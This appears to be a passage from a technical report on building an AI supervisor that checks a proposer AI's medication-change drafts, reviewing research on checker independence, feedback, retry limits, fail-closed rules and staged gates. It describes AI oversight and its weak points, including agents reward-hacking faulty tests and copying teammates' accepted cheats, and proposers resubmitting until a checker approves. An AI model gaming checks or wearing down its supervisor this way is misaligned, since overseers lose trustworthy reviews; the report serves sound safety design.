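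A weaker supervisor would cancel that gain. If the model from the other family missed the problem in 9% of cases rather than 5%, the total would be 154, slightly worse than before the change. This may be why Sion and April's verifier from another provider did no better than the builder's own tests.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The hospital could put two opposite statements to both models in separate sessions, such as "The draft uses the newest potassium result" and "There is a newer potassium result than the one in the draft." Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they must have made an error in common. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors for written answers. In the rest, both models consistently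 chose the wrong statement, which this method can't distinguish from both being right.

### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) is a protocol for auditing AI agents. It replaces the label "independent" with separate grades from 0 to 3 for principal, substrate and evidence. The principal grade depends on who controls the checker. The substrate grade depends on the technical parts the checker shares with the system it checks, including the model, training data, tools, safety filters and hosting. The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. The same questions apply to an AI supervisor.

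| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation, paid by the one under audit | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
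| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component and a separate route to the data | Records made inside hardware that proves which code ran |

If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't go above 1. The auditor publishes all three grades, and the lowest becomes the overall grade. Suppose a second hospital team runs a supervisor built on another vendor's model and tools, but relies on logs that the proposer's vendor controls. Its grades are 1, 2 and 1, so its overall grade is 1. Handing the supervisor to a regulator would raise the first grade to 3 but leave the overall grade at 1, because the proposer's vendor could still rewrite the logs.

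Ghanem and Al-Bander justify the weakest-axis rule by imagining someone who wants an undeserved pass and can attack the easiest axis. An auditor controlled by the wrong person will approve anything, one that uses the same model as the agent will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support any account of what happened. Defeating one axis is enough to get the pass, so averaging the axes would overstate the protection.

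The argument is less convincing for a hospital that mainly worries about honest mistakes, since these aren't aimed at the weakest axis. In the protocol's own numerical model, an internal team with a different model, a rule checker and tamper-proof records found at least 51.6% of the agent's missed faults in every class. An outside firm that used the agent's own model family found only 8.9% in its worst class. The firm's records had an evidence grade of 2 rather than the internal team's 3, but that made no difference to the results in this model. The internal team also did better than the proposed minimum for high-risk systems, which scored 45.8%, yet it would fail that minimum because of who employs it. These percentages depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, so they don't predict how a real audit would perform, but they are a reason to read all three grades rather than only the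 lowest.

A checker made of ordinary code has no model or training data to share with the proposer, so its substrate grade under the protocol depends only on how it gets its data. A rule that holds any increase when potassium is above 5.0 could score a 3 if it queries the laboratory over its own connection. If it reads the number from the draft, it uses the same 4.6. Even with a separate connection, the rule can repeat a person's mistake if whoever wrote it also configured the proposer and misunderstood the policy.

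The supervisor also can't tell from a high grade what the checker covers. The potassium rule will never detect a prescription for trimethoprim. Similarly, the 4.6 is a real, unaltered result and would pass every test on the evidence axis. The protocol therefore requires important records to include, separately, whether the reading was complete, which population it came from and what it left out. If the record had been marked "hospital clinics only, urgent care excluded", the supervisor would have known to look further.

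Outsiders can rarely work out such grades from what developers publish. Of the 63 public documents Shi and DiFranzo examined, 4 showed a clearly independent validator, 36 described its independence partly, 20 left it unclear, 2 showed that it was missing, and the question did not apply to 1. To count as clear, a document had to show that the checker either was separate from the component that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model a second time didn't automatically qualify. By comparison, 40 of the documents clearly described the agent's tools. One person did most of the classifying. The sample also favoured detailed documents, so typical public documentation may be even less informative.

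Shi and DiFranzo want developers to state who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from what the agent used, and what happens when a check fails. A hospital can ask a vendor the same questions before signing a contract.

### CrossAudit: a checker from another company

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, August 2026) describes a system for supervising AI agents that do scientific research, which can run only if the checker is independent of the proposer. One company's model produces the work in small pieces, and a different company's model audits each piece against rules written by a person.

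The design uses two models with different weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as producer and auditor. The auditor sees only the finished work, never the producer's prompts or reasoning. Each model has its own credentials, so neither can alter the other's records. Scripts check whatever they can before the auditor reads anything, because Dong and Chen expect models from different companies to share some errors. No model can overrule a failed script check, and disputes unresolved after three rounds go to a person. One weakness is that a configuration file identifies the vendors, and nothing proves which model answered.

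A similar system supervised one of the authors' own chemistry projects. A Claude-based agent did the research and an OpenAI-based agent audited it. Over 21 audits, the auditor raised 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that the research agent had fixed 20 of them. The typical audit took six minutes. The project had no comparison group, so it isn't known how many of these problems a Claude-based auditor would have found.

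Dong and Chen also ran a trial with 43 planted defects in 20 pieces of work, plus 10 clean pieces. The Claude auditor found 38 defects and blocked none of the clean work. The GPT-5.1 auditor found 41 but blocked all 30 pieces, so its verdicts were no more informative than always answering "block". Much of the disagreement seems to come from one rule that required every number to have a unit and a source. Some numbers in the clean files had no source. Claude applied the rule as its author intended and let them pass, while GPT-5.1 applied it literally.

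The trial can't show which company's model audits better, because the answer key was public by mistake, each model ran only once, and the two ran under different conditions. It did expose an ambiguous rule, which Dong and Chen then rewrote. A second reader with the same habits as the first might not have revealed the problem. A hospital would get the same benefit if its supervisor flagged that it's unclear whether "latest clinic result" includes urgent care.

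### The limits of adding more readers

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test from November. A small Claude model had written short programs, and Dong selected 110 that passed the tests the model had been shown but failed hidden ones. Their faults resemble the errors that remain after a proposer has checked its own work. An OpenAI model, the system's standard auditor, caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Twenty readings spread over three sets of models caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of correct programs.

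In forty readings, six sets of models raised no objection to 32 of the 110 faulty programs (29%). Unclear tasks may explain most of these misses better than a weakness the models share, since two AI raters judged that in 25 of the 32 cases the written task didn't specify what the program should do. One of the raters had also designed the study, so that count is uncertain. If it is roughly right, many of these faults can't be fixed by adding another checker and instead require someone to write a clearer rule, because the task lacks the information needed to recognize them.

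Dong also tried replacing the standard auditor with a stronger model from the same company as the program's author. After eight readings each, the replacement had caught 26.4 percentage points fewer faults. This doesn't settle whether the company matters, because the replacement also flagged only 3.3% of correct programs and ran on settings that made its readings nearly identical. When Dong counted every objection rather than only the serious ones, the replacement caught more faults than the standard auditor, 59.1% against 34.5%, but raised more false alarms.

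Combining different kinds of checker can catch errors that one kind misses. In one experiment, scripts compared the numbers in scientific reports with the files they came from. The scripts caught all 49 reports in which the numbers disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in every file. The AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, 21 of them for sound reasons, usually by working out the answer itself. In another experiment, with 140 faulty data tables, a rule-based validator caught 92 and the AI auditor caught 65. Together they caught 112 and wrongly flagged only 4 of 140 clean tables.

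The 25 consistent falsehoods are the closest parallel to the spironolactone draft. If the proposer writes 4.6 in both its draft and its summary of the patient's history, a script that compares the two will find no mismatch.

### What to pay for first

A designer who can't afford every kind of independence should start with the cheap ones that the others depend on. The evidence supports roughly this order:

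1. **Take control of the check away from the proposer.** The prescribing system should refuse any change without the supervisor's approval, and the proposer should have no means of configuring the supervisor or switching it off. This is mostly a matter of permissions. The team that runs the supervisor shouldn't earn a bonus for approvals either.

2. **Give the supervisor its own evidence.** It needs to read laboratory results and prescriptions directly from the systems that hold them. For the spironolactone draft this would have been enough, even if both systems ran on the same model.

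3. **Start from a fresh context.** The supervisor should see the patient's messages and the draft but not the proposer's reasoning. This costs some extra computing, and it is the only kind of separation that found more faults in Sion and April's experiment.

4. **Put firm rules into code.** A script shares no training with the proposer and gives the same answer every time. Someone who didn't configure the proposer should write it, working from the hospital's policy.

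5. **Then consider a different model.** The hospital should try several candidates on errors the proposer is known to have made and choose the one that misses fewest at a tolerable false alarm rate, whichever company built it. It can't buy separate training data in the same way, because developers disclose too little about what they used.

6. **Pay for a separate developer last.** A second organisation can catch a misreading that the first built into both systems, and ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme requires separate development of its two agents. But it is expensive, and it adds little if both organisations use the same model and the same patient summary.

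This order assumes that most errors are accidents. If one company sells both systems and would lose the contract if serious errors came to light, the hospital has a reason to rank the separate developer much higher.

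## Fixing what the supervisor may say and do

A supervisor with its own evidence and a fresh context can still end up telling the proposer what to do if it is allowed to say too much when it objects. It can also end up approving nearly anything if the proposer can keep trying. Making the supervisor more independent fixes neither problem, so the designer has to limit the supervisor's powers separately for each verdict it can give.

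### What each verdict requires

The supervisor should approve a proposal only after completing a check, not merely because it has no objection. For the spironolactone increase, it must first find the newest potassium and kidney results, compare them with the hospital's limits and confirm that someone authorised the change. Dong and Chen treat missing evidence as a finding, and Wu and colleagues allow no approval while any uncertainty remains. An approval should also cover only the exact draft and results the supervisor read. If a new potassium result arrives before the prescription changes, the approval should lapse.

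A supervisor can easily misjudge what has been authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that allows or blocks the riskier actions of a coding agent. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A medical supervisor could make the same mistake with a cardiologist's note reading "increase as tolerated", which doesn't authorise an increase when the patient's potassium is 5.8.

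A stop should cite a written rule and the fact that breaks it. Dong and Chen's auditor can block work only under a rule that a person has marked as blocking. Its other remarks go on file for someone to read later and don't delay the work. Under that arrangement, a supervisor can't stop a sound spironolactone draft just because it prefers a different drug. The supervisor should not just stop a draft when doing nothing leaves the patient at risk.

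Returning a draft makes sense only if the proposer can fix the problem, for example by adding a missing potassium result. The proposer can't repair a broken laboratory connection or decide what an ambiguous rule means, so those cases should go to a person.

Routing needs a named recipient who is on duty, a deadline, and enough evidence to decide from. Sion and April argue that people can settle a disputed verdict quickly if they see which tests the builder disputes and why, but not if they see only "block". Routing is also easy to overuse. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and a pharmacist who approves nearly everything will probably start to skim. If a written rule settles the case and waiting is safe, the supervisor should apply the rule.

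### Where a reason becomes a proposal

Suppose the supervisor returned the 50 mg draft instead of routing it. It could send any of these messages.

| Message | What the proposer learns | What it can draft next | Who chooses the next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stopped" | Something is wrong | Anything, including 50 mg with better arguments | The proposer, by guesswork |
| "Stopped: potassium above limit" | Which fact broke which rule | The present dose, a lower dose, a pause or a repeat test | The proposer |
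| "Halve the dose" | What the supervisor wants | 12.5 mg | The supervisor |

"Potassium above limit" is a reason, because it is a claim about the existing draft that anyone can check against a result and a rule. "Halve the dose" is a proposal, because it determines what happens to the patient next. One practical way to tell them apart is to read the message without the draft. A nurse could still carry out "halve the dose", but "potassium 5.8, limit for an increase 5.0" contains no instruction to carry out.

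A supervisor's reason can also imply a proposal. "Potassium is too high for anything above 12.5 mg" describes a fault, but it also points the proposer to a dose of 12.5 mg. Models tend to give such hints when they explain themselves freely. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARBITER to judge programs written for coding competitions. It returns a verdict, a diagnosis in ordinary language and code that generates an input on which the program should fail. Three programmers examined 400 of its diagnoses. Of the 163 that correctly identified a real bug, 54% also suggested a fix, though the training never rewarded ARBITER for this. A designer who wants only reasons should therefore replace free text with a form that has fields for the rule, the result, its date and its source.

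Such a form would hold much the same information as the counterexamples that Sion and April's verifier returns. Their verifier also withholds its test code, so that the builder can't write a program that passes that one test and little else. Returning only a counterexample keeps checking separate from proposing, because the supervisor never has to judge its own repair.

A counterexample is also easier to dispute than an instruction. The proposer could reply that the 5.8 came from a damaged blood sample, and someone could check. In Deng and colleagues' audit, the failing inputs helped separate good diagnoses from bad ones, breaking the program for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses but only 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. However, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a draft is safe.

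### The case for letting the checker suggest fixes

Sometimes the supervisor has the answer but is not allowed to give it. The proposer then needs at least one more round and might never find the answer by itself.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, measured how much this can matter. They had two small models plan their way through 50 text adventure games, with up to four attempts per game. Ordinary code rejected any plan that contained an impossible command.

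| What the model learned after a rejection | Games won by Qwen 14B | Games won by Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A command was not allowed | 28% | 16% |
| Which command failed, and where | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus a list of allowed commands | 72% | 58% |

In a subset of 15 games, models that received only the basic error message won no more games with eight attempts than with four, so the extra attempts did not make up for the missing information.

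This is good evidence against a supervisor that says too little, but the list wasn't quite a suggested fix. The code copied up to 12 allowed commands in the game's order without ranking them, and the model still had to choose. A hospital could do the same by listing the options its written protocol permits at a potassium level of 5.8. If the protocol permits only one option, quoting it amounts to a proposal, but the proposal comes from the committee that wrote the protocol.

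Deng and colleagues' results are less favorable to a supervisor that may give only counterexamples. They had two models revise faulty programs using ARBITER's verdict and either its diagnosis or its failing input. The diagnosis led to higher scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. On the hardest problems, one model, keeping the first version that ARBITER accepted, averaged 32.8 points with the diagnosis and 26.3 with the failing input. Many diagnoses contained a fix, which may account for part of the advantage, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the fixes from that of the explanations.

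Older medical evidence also favours suggestions, with an exception. *The ICE-AKI study*, which tested electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, cites two systematic reviews in which software for clinicians did better when it gave recommendations rather than just assessments. But a 2009 review of randomised trials, *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing*, mentions a heart failure trial in which one group received suggestions based on guidelines and the other received those plus more based on the patient's symptoms. The second group had more hospital admissions. In both cases the software advised clinicians, who could reject a bad idea.

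Other experiments found that a reason, or even a bare verdict, provides most of the benefit. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), error messages from a proof checker raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7%, although the models also had more attempts at each proof. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to build graphs that met a list of constraints. A plain pass or fail produced 75% of the gain from feedback, and detailed errors produced the rest. GPT-4o-mini is old, and newer models may make better use of detail.

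In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) separated the value of feedback from the value of another attempt. They gave two models difficult theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With four fresh attempts, a Qwen model solved 45 of 167 problems. It solved 40 when it saw its earlier failed proof and the error message, and only 18 when it saw the failed proof alone. DeepSeek-Prover solved 34 of 137 problems with fresh attempts, 12 with the failed proof and its error message, and 14 with the failed proof alone. Both models tended to copy the failed proof, DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8% of attempts.

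These results probably differ because the feedback contained different things. In the games, the list gave the models information they couldn't otherwise get, while in Lean they already had the whole problem. The spironolactone case is more like the games, because the proposer lacks the 5.8. Once it has that number, it can consult the same dosing guidance as the supervisor. The hospital should therefore send the missing fact and have the proposer redraft in a new session, without the old draft.

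None of these experiments measured the harm from a wrong suggestion that nobody else checks. Suppose the supervisor catches 285 of the 300 serious errors and suggests a new dose each time. If 5% of its suggestions are wrong, and the proposer adopts them all and the supervisor approves them, about 14 patients get a wrong dose. If the proposer redrafts the 285 doses itself and gets 20% wrong, there are 57 faulty redrafts, and a supervisor that misses 5% of them approves about 3. These rates are assumptions, but they show that separating the roles can be safer even when the proposer gets doses wrong four times as often as the supervisor. The two designs would be equally safe if 1% of the supervisor's suggestions were wrong.

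A hospital that still wants suggestions from the supervisor can apply the bank rule that an edited payment needs a new checker. The supervisor may then suggest a dose, but only to the pharmacist, who decides.

### How retries turn a checker into a selector

Returning drafts creates a different danger if the proposer can resubmit without limit. The system keeps generating drafts until the supervisor approves one, so the supervisor becomes a selector. This can work well when some drafts are good. Deng and colleagues used ARBITER to choose among 64 programs for each problem, which raised the share of correct answers on one benchmark from 66.2% to 82.6%. But if every draft is faulty, the supervisor ends up approving one whose fault it can't see.

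Let m be the chance that the supervisor approves a faulty draft. The chance that at least one of k faulty drafts gets through is

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − m)^k

| Drafts submitted (k) | m = 5% | m = 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 42.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 84.5% |

The 17% column uses the miss rate that Anthropic measured. At m = 5%, about 68 of the heart failure proposer's 300 errors would get through with five tries at each, compared with 15 with one try.

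The formula assumes that every resubmission is still faulty and has the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier results. Real proposers often fix the fault. If the proposer fixed it in half of its redrafts, and the supervisor approved every corrected draft, about 28 of the 300 errors would get through within five tries.

The chances may not be independent either. A potassium limit written in code gives the same result every time, so resubmitting an unchanged draft gains nothing. A proposer that learns from each rejection how to word the next draft does better than the formula predicts. If its chances of passing on five successive tries were 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, its chance of passing at least once would be 56%.

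OpenAI and Anthropic both cap retries in their coding agents. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that approves or denies actions outside the agent's restricted workspace. The software ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. It also instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Anthropic's limit is 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, after which a person takes over, or the process ends if no person is available.

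The caps leave room for useful retries. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports that the agent usually finds a safer way or asks.

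OpenAI's count of consecutive denials resets after anything other than a denial, so a harmless request between two bad ones would restart it. The limit of 10 in 50 would still apply. A hospital should count drafts by patient and drug, across sessions, so that a request for 37.5 mg the next morning counts as a second attempt at the same increase.

Two returns, for three drafts in all, would be a reasonable starting limit. If the third draft also fails, the supervisor should route the case with every draft and objection attached. A third draft that passes still deserves a closer look, because each extra try is another chance for a mistake in the check to let a bad draft through.

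### How one approved cheat spreads

The retry formula treats each proposer separately, but agents often see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems. Each problem had one faulty test that honest code fails. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy that test and allowed agents to give up and explain why. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

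Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated more without seeing an example when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted (30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence).

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, because most agents still copied code labelled "rejected". When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the submissions, which is the closest of these experiments to a check-only supervisor. It approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A reviewer that accurate would probably stop most of the copies too, but each copy adds work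 and could be missed.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when it contained a cheat the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks also gave models an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because honest work could never pass. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. A proposer of heart failure drugs can normally get a sound draft approved, so it has less to gain from copying a bad one.

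Even so, the hospital should keep old drafts and their verdicts out of the proposer's view. If the proposer can see that the supervisor once approved a draft that relied on a five-week-old potassium result, it could copy the approach in other drafts. Starting a new session for each patient should also help. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty.

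### When the proposer drafts nothing

A supervisor that sees only proposals can't step in when the proposer fails to suggest a needed change. Suppose the patient's potassium comes back at 5.8 and the proposer suggests no change that week. The supervisor has nothing to check, and the patient keeps taking 25 mg. Her case isn't among the 10,000 proposals, so it doesn't affect the miss rate either.

Omissions may account for most of the danger in medical AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of medical consultations that includes a "do nothing" option, so that researchers can measure the harm of inaction. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports newer results from the benchmark for 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *Deliberative multi-agent large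 language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), which cites an earlier version of the benchmark, says the omissions included diagnoses, warning signs and treatment steps. In those cases the AI had still written an answer that a checker could read.

A required checklist can catch omissions in a draft. The hospital could require a date for the next potassium and kidney tests in every proposal to increase spironolactone. The supervisor would return any draft without one, which is still only checking. But the proposer may learn to fill in the fields by rote, and a checklist doesn't help when there is no draft.

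A timer deals with cases where the other AI proposes nothing. The hospital could require a decision on each patient every two weeks, even if the decision is "no change" with a reason. The supervisor can then judge "no change" like any other proposal, and if no decision arrives, the timer alerts the pharmacist. Wu and colleagues do something similar for hospital coordination, with a system that follows each task until it is finished and alerts staff to delays. The timer still counts as checking because it doesn't propose treatment. The drawback is the number of decisions, which would be 26,000 a year for an assumed 1,000 patients.

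Watching the patient's results directly is faster. The supervisor could receive every potassium result and route the case if one is above 5.5 and no draft follows within a day. That would catch the 5.8 in this example, but the supervisor would then be deciding which patients need attention, which is arguably more than checking. It is still a check if a written rule triggers the alert and the message includes only the gap, such as "potassium 5.8, no review in 24 hours". A model that reads the whole record and concludes that a patient would benefit from a new drug is a second proposer, and its proposals need their own checker.

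### Failing closed or failing open

Sometimes the supervisor can't give a verdict because its server is down, the laboratory connection has failed or its reply is unreadable. The system can then either block the proposal (fail closed) or carry it out unchecked (fail open).

Dong and Chen's protocol blocks anything that hasn't been audited, under the rule "no audit, no admission", and sends unreadable audit reports to a person. OpenAI reports a time-out separately from a denial, with a note that a time-out alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. A hospital should also report the two separately, because a proposer that mistakes an outage for an objection might abandon a sound dose change or alter it for no reason.

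Which failure is worse depends on the harm from delay. If 3% of proposals are seriously wrong, failing open lets through 3 errors in every 100 proposals, and failing closed delays 97 sound changes. Failing closed therefore does less harm only if a wrong change is on average more than about 32 times as harmful as a delayed one:

harm of a wrong change ÷ harm of a delay > 97 ÷ 3 ≈ 32

A spironolactone increase easily meets that condition during a short outage, because another half-day on 25 mg makes almost no difference, while a wrong increase could be fatal. But if a patient's potassium has reached 6.2, delaying a proposal to pause the drug could be dangerous, while pausing it wrongly for a day would usually do little harm.

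The hospital should therefore set the failure rule for each type of change rather than for the whole system. Increases can fail closed. A short pause in spironolactone could fail open if a pharmacist reviews it the same day. Not every reduction should fail open, because suddenly stopping a beta blocker, another common heart failure drug, can cause harm. Changes that are unsafe both to delay and to carry out unchecked should go to the pharmacist on call. If the 10,000 proposals arrive evenly over 250 working days, a one-day outage would leave 40 to review, which would take about two hours.

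People are also tempted to remove a check that fails closed too often. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who tired of approval prompts and switched to an unrestricted mode or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizeable minority allowed every command that began with "python". Hospital staff under pressure would probably find ways around a supervisor that kept blocking urgent changes. It is safer to give them an official override that covers one prescription, expires after one use and records who used it.

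## Building the check in stages

A supervisor that investigated every proposal from scratch would be slow and expensive, and one that only applied fixed rules would miss any error the rules didn't cover. A designer can combine quick checks with thorough ones, but must then decide which checks can approve a proposal on their own. A wrong choice can undo the benefit of having several good checks.

### Rules, judgement and audits

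| Kind of check | What it does with the spironolactone draft | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Compares the potassium result with the limit of 5.0 | Any danger without a rule, such as a new trimethoprim prescription |
| Model's judgement | Reads the draft and the notes and decides whether an increase makes sense | Facts missing from what it receives, such as the 5.8 |
| Evidence-seeking audit | Searches laboratory results, prescriptions and letters for anything that contradicts the draft | Facts nobody recorded, such as a salt substitute the patient never mentioned |

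Rules take very little time to run. In ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues' supervisor for hospital coordination, the rule check typically took 13 milliseconds, while the language model took about 27 seconds to write the proposal. A rule also always gives the same answer for the same input.

A model's judgement is useful where the evidence is free text, such as a cardiologist's letter, but it is less consistent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model-based checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions in three runs and missed 13, then 10, then 16.

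An audit takes longer because the checker looks for evidence. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared the two approaches in code review at OpenAI. A GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and permission to run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

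The audit can be short. The reviewer still found a large share of known serious bugs when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code, and giving it more tokens mostly reduced false alarms. But the test contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so nobody knows how many other bugs a short audit would miss.

Macedo ranks checks in five levels: exact tests, written rules, delayed real-world results, a model's opinion and a person's approval. He warns, "Do not pretend that level 4 is level 1", meaning that a model's score is still an opinion even when it is a number. He classified 50 published designs for coding agents and found that 70% relied mainly on exact tests or written rules and 22% on a model's opinion. For spironolactone, the delayed real-world result would be the next potassium test, which comes after the patient has taken the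 tablets.

### ClinGuard's five gates

ClinGuard puts each proposal through five gates in a fixed order. Wu and colleagues have built them only for placing patients in nursing facilities, and heart failure care is on their list of future uses. Applied to the spironolactone draft, the gates would work roughly like this:

1. Permissions and privacy. The proposer must have permission to act for this patient and to make this kind of change. ClinGuard also limits what outside tools receive. A guideline search gets the care setting and the type of insurance, but never the patient's name, birth date or record number.

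2. A source for every claim. "Potassium 4.6" must point to a laboratory result, and "no side effects" must point to a note or a message. Claims without a source go back to the proposer.

3. Policy and prerequisites. The gate applies the hospital's rule against increases when potassium is above 5.0. In Wu and colleagues' own example, the proposer tries to send a referral to a nursing facility without a required screening form, and the supervisor returns it with a request for the form.

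4. Completeness and consistency. The draft needs a dose, a start date and a date for the next blood test, and these must agree with one another.

5. Risk tier and accountable owner. The system sets the level of risk, names the person responsible and checks for any signature that the level requires.

The 4.6 would pass the second gate, because a source proves only that a result exists, not that it is the newest. The third gate would catch the problem only if it used the 5.8.

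No gate can approve a proposal by itself, and the sequence stops at the first failure. Stopping there keeps each objection simple, but it can waste attempts. Suppose the hospital allows two returns, and the spironolactone draft uses both, one for a missing source and one for a missing permission, before any rule has checked the patient's potassium. Since rules run in milliseconds, the hospital could run them all at once and return every failure together.

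The last gate also limits how much work ClinGuard could save. High-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, and only low-risk administrative tasks can go ahead unsigned. A spironolactone increase would therefore wait for a signature even if it passed every other gate.

Strict gates also depend on complete records. In Wu and colleagues' timing tests, ClinGuard approved none of 674 proposals, partly because the old hospital records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact details. At a hospital with similar gaps, the supervisor would send every proposal to staff.

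### Judging against a frozen record

Before the proposer drafts anything, ClinGuard takes a time-stamped snapshot of the patient's data. It also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes if any of the data change. The supervisor then judges the proposal only against that snapshot. In the nursing facility example, the system took the snapshot 34 seconds after the doctor's order.

Freezing the data prevents the proposer and the supervisor from disagreeing merely because a result arrived between their readings. It also lets an investigator see later what data was available to the system at the time, and stops anyone from justifying a decision with data that arrived afterwards.

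A snapshot can still be incomplete. ClinGuard's example queries the record system for the patient's most recent creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The same query for potassium would return the 5.8 if the urgent care clinic's results reach that system. If they don't, the snapshot will contain the 4.6.

The snapshot can also go out of date while a proposal waits for a signature. The hospital should query the record again just before the prescription changes, so that the approval lapses if a new result has arrived. This second query only needs to cover the results that the rules use. Comparing the whole snapshot would be too sensitive, because a routine temperature reading would change the hash.

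### Why people write the rules

People write ClinGuard's rules and keep them outside the process that trains or tunes the proposer. Wu and colleagues argue that a supervisor that learned its rules from AI feedback could drift towards approving unsafe actions, and that a proposer trained against the rules could learn to exploit their limits.

Trębacz and colleagues apply similar reasoning to code review at OpenAI. They use one checker to train the model that writes code and another to review its finished work. Many false alarms are acceptable in training, but the reviewer must raise few enough to keep developers' trust. The researchers also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may pick up habits that make later review harder. They argue this from experience and don't report an experiment that tests it.

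Written rules are also easier to govern. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) points out that principles trained into a model's weights leave no separate document to version, audit or withdraw. If a hospital lowers its potassium limit, it can change one line of a written rule and record who approved the change. Kumar and Jha add that experts in the field must be able to write the rules themselves, which is difficult in the formal languages that computers check most reliably.

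Each rule needs an owner, a review date and someone to decide when to retire it. Wu and colleagues admit that ClinGuard can record this work but can't provide the people to do it. Keeping the rules out of the proposer's training also depends on its vendor. If the vendor trains its next model on the supervisor's verdicts, the rules are no longer separate from the training, so the hospital's contract should forbid this.

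### Turning vague words into limits

Clinical policies are full of words such as "stable" that a computer can't apply directly. ClinGuard replaces "haemodynamically unstable", which means that a patient's circulation is failing, with three measurable conditions. A patient counts as unstable if any of them is true:

- mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, has been below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes
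- the patient is receiving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure
- lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, is at least 4 mmol/L

If the system has neither blood pressure readings nor vasopressor data, the answer is "unknown" and the case goes to the attending doctor. Where structured data are missing, a small model may read the notes and suggest an answer with a confidence score. Any answer scoring below 0.9 becomes "unknown". Wu and colleagues chose 0.9 as a cautious starting point and haven't yet calibrated it on hospital data.

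This definition still has a gap. If a patient has no blood pressure readings and her record shows no vasopressor, the "unknown" condition isn't met, so the rule, read literally, would treat her as not unstable. Precise wording lets a reviewer find such mistakes before the rule goes live.

The hospital could define "latest potassium" in the same way: the newest result from any laboratory, including urgent care, taken within the last 14 days (an assumed limit). If there is no such result, the answer is "unknown" and the draft goes to the pharmacist. This definition would have ruled out the 4.6 in the spironolactone case, because that result was five weeks old. "Still breathless" is harder, because it usually appears only in notes and messages. A model can check that someone recorded it, but a person should decide whether it justifies a higher dose.

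### Which stages may approve

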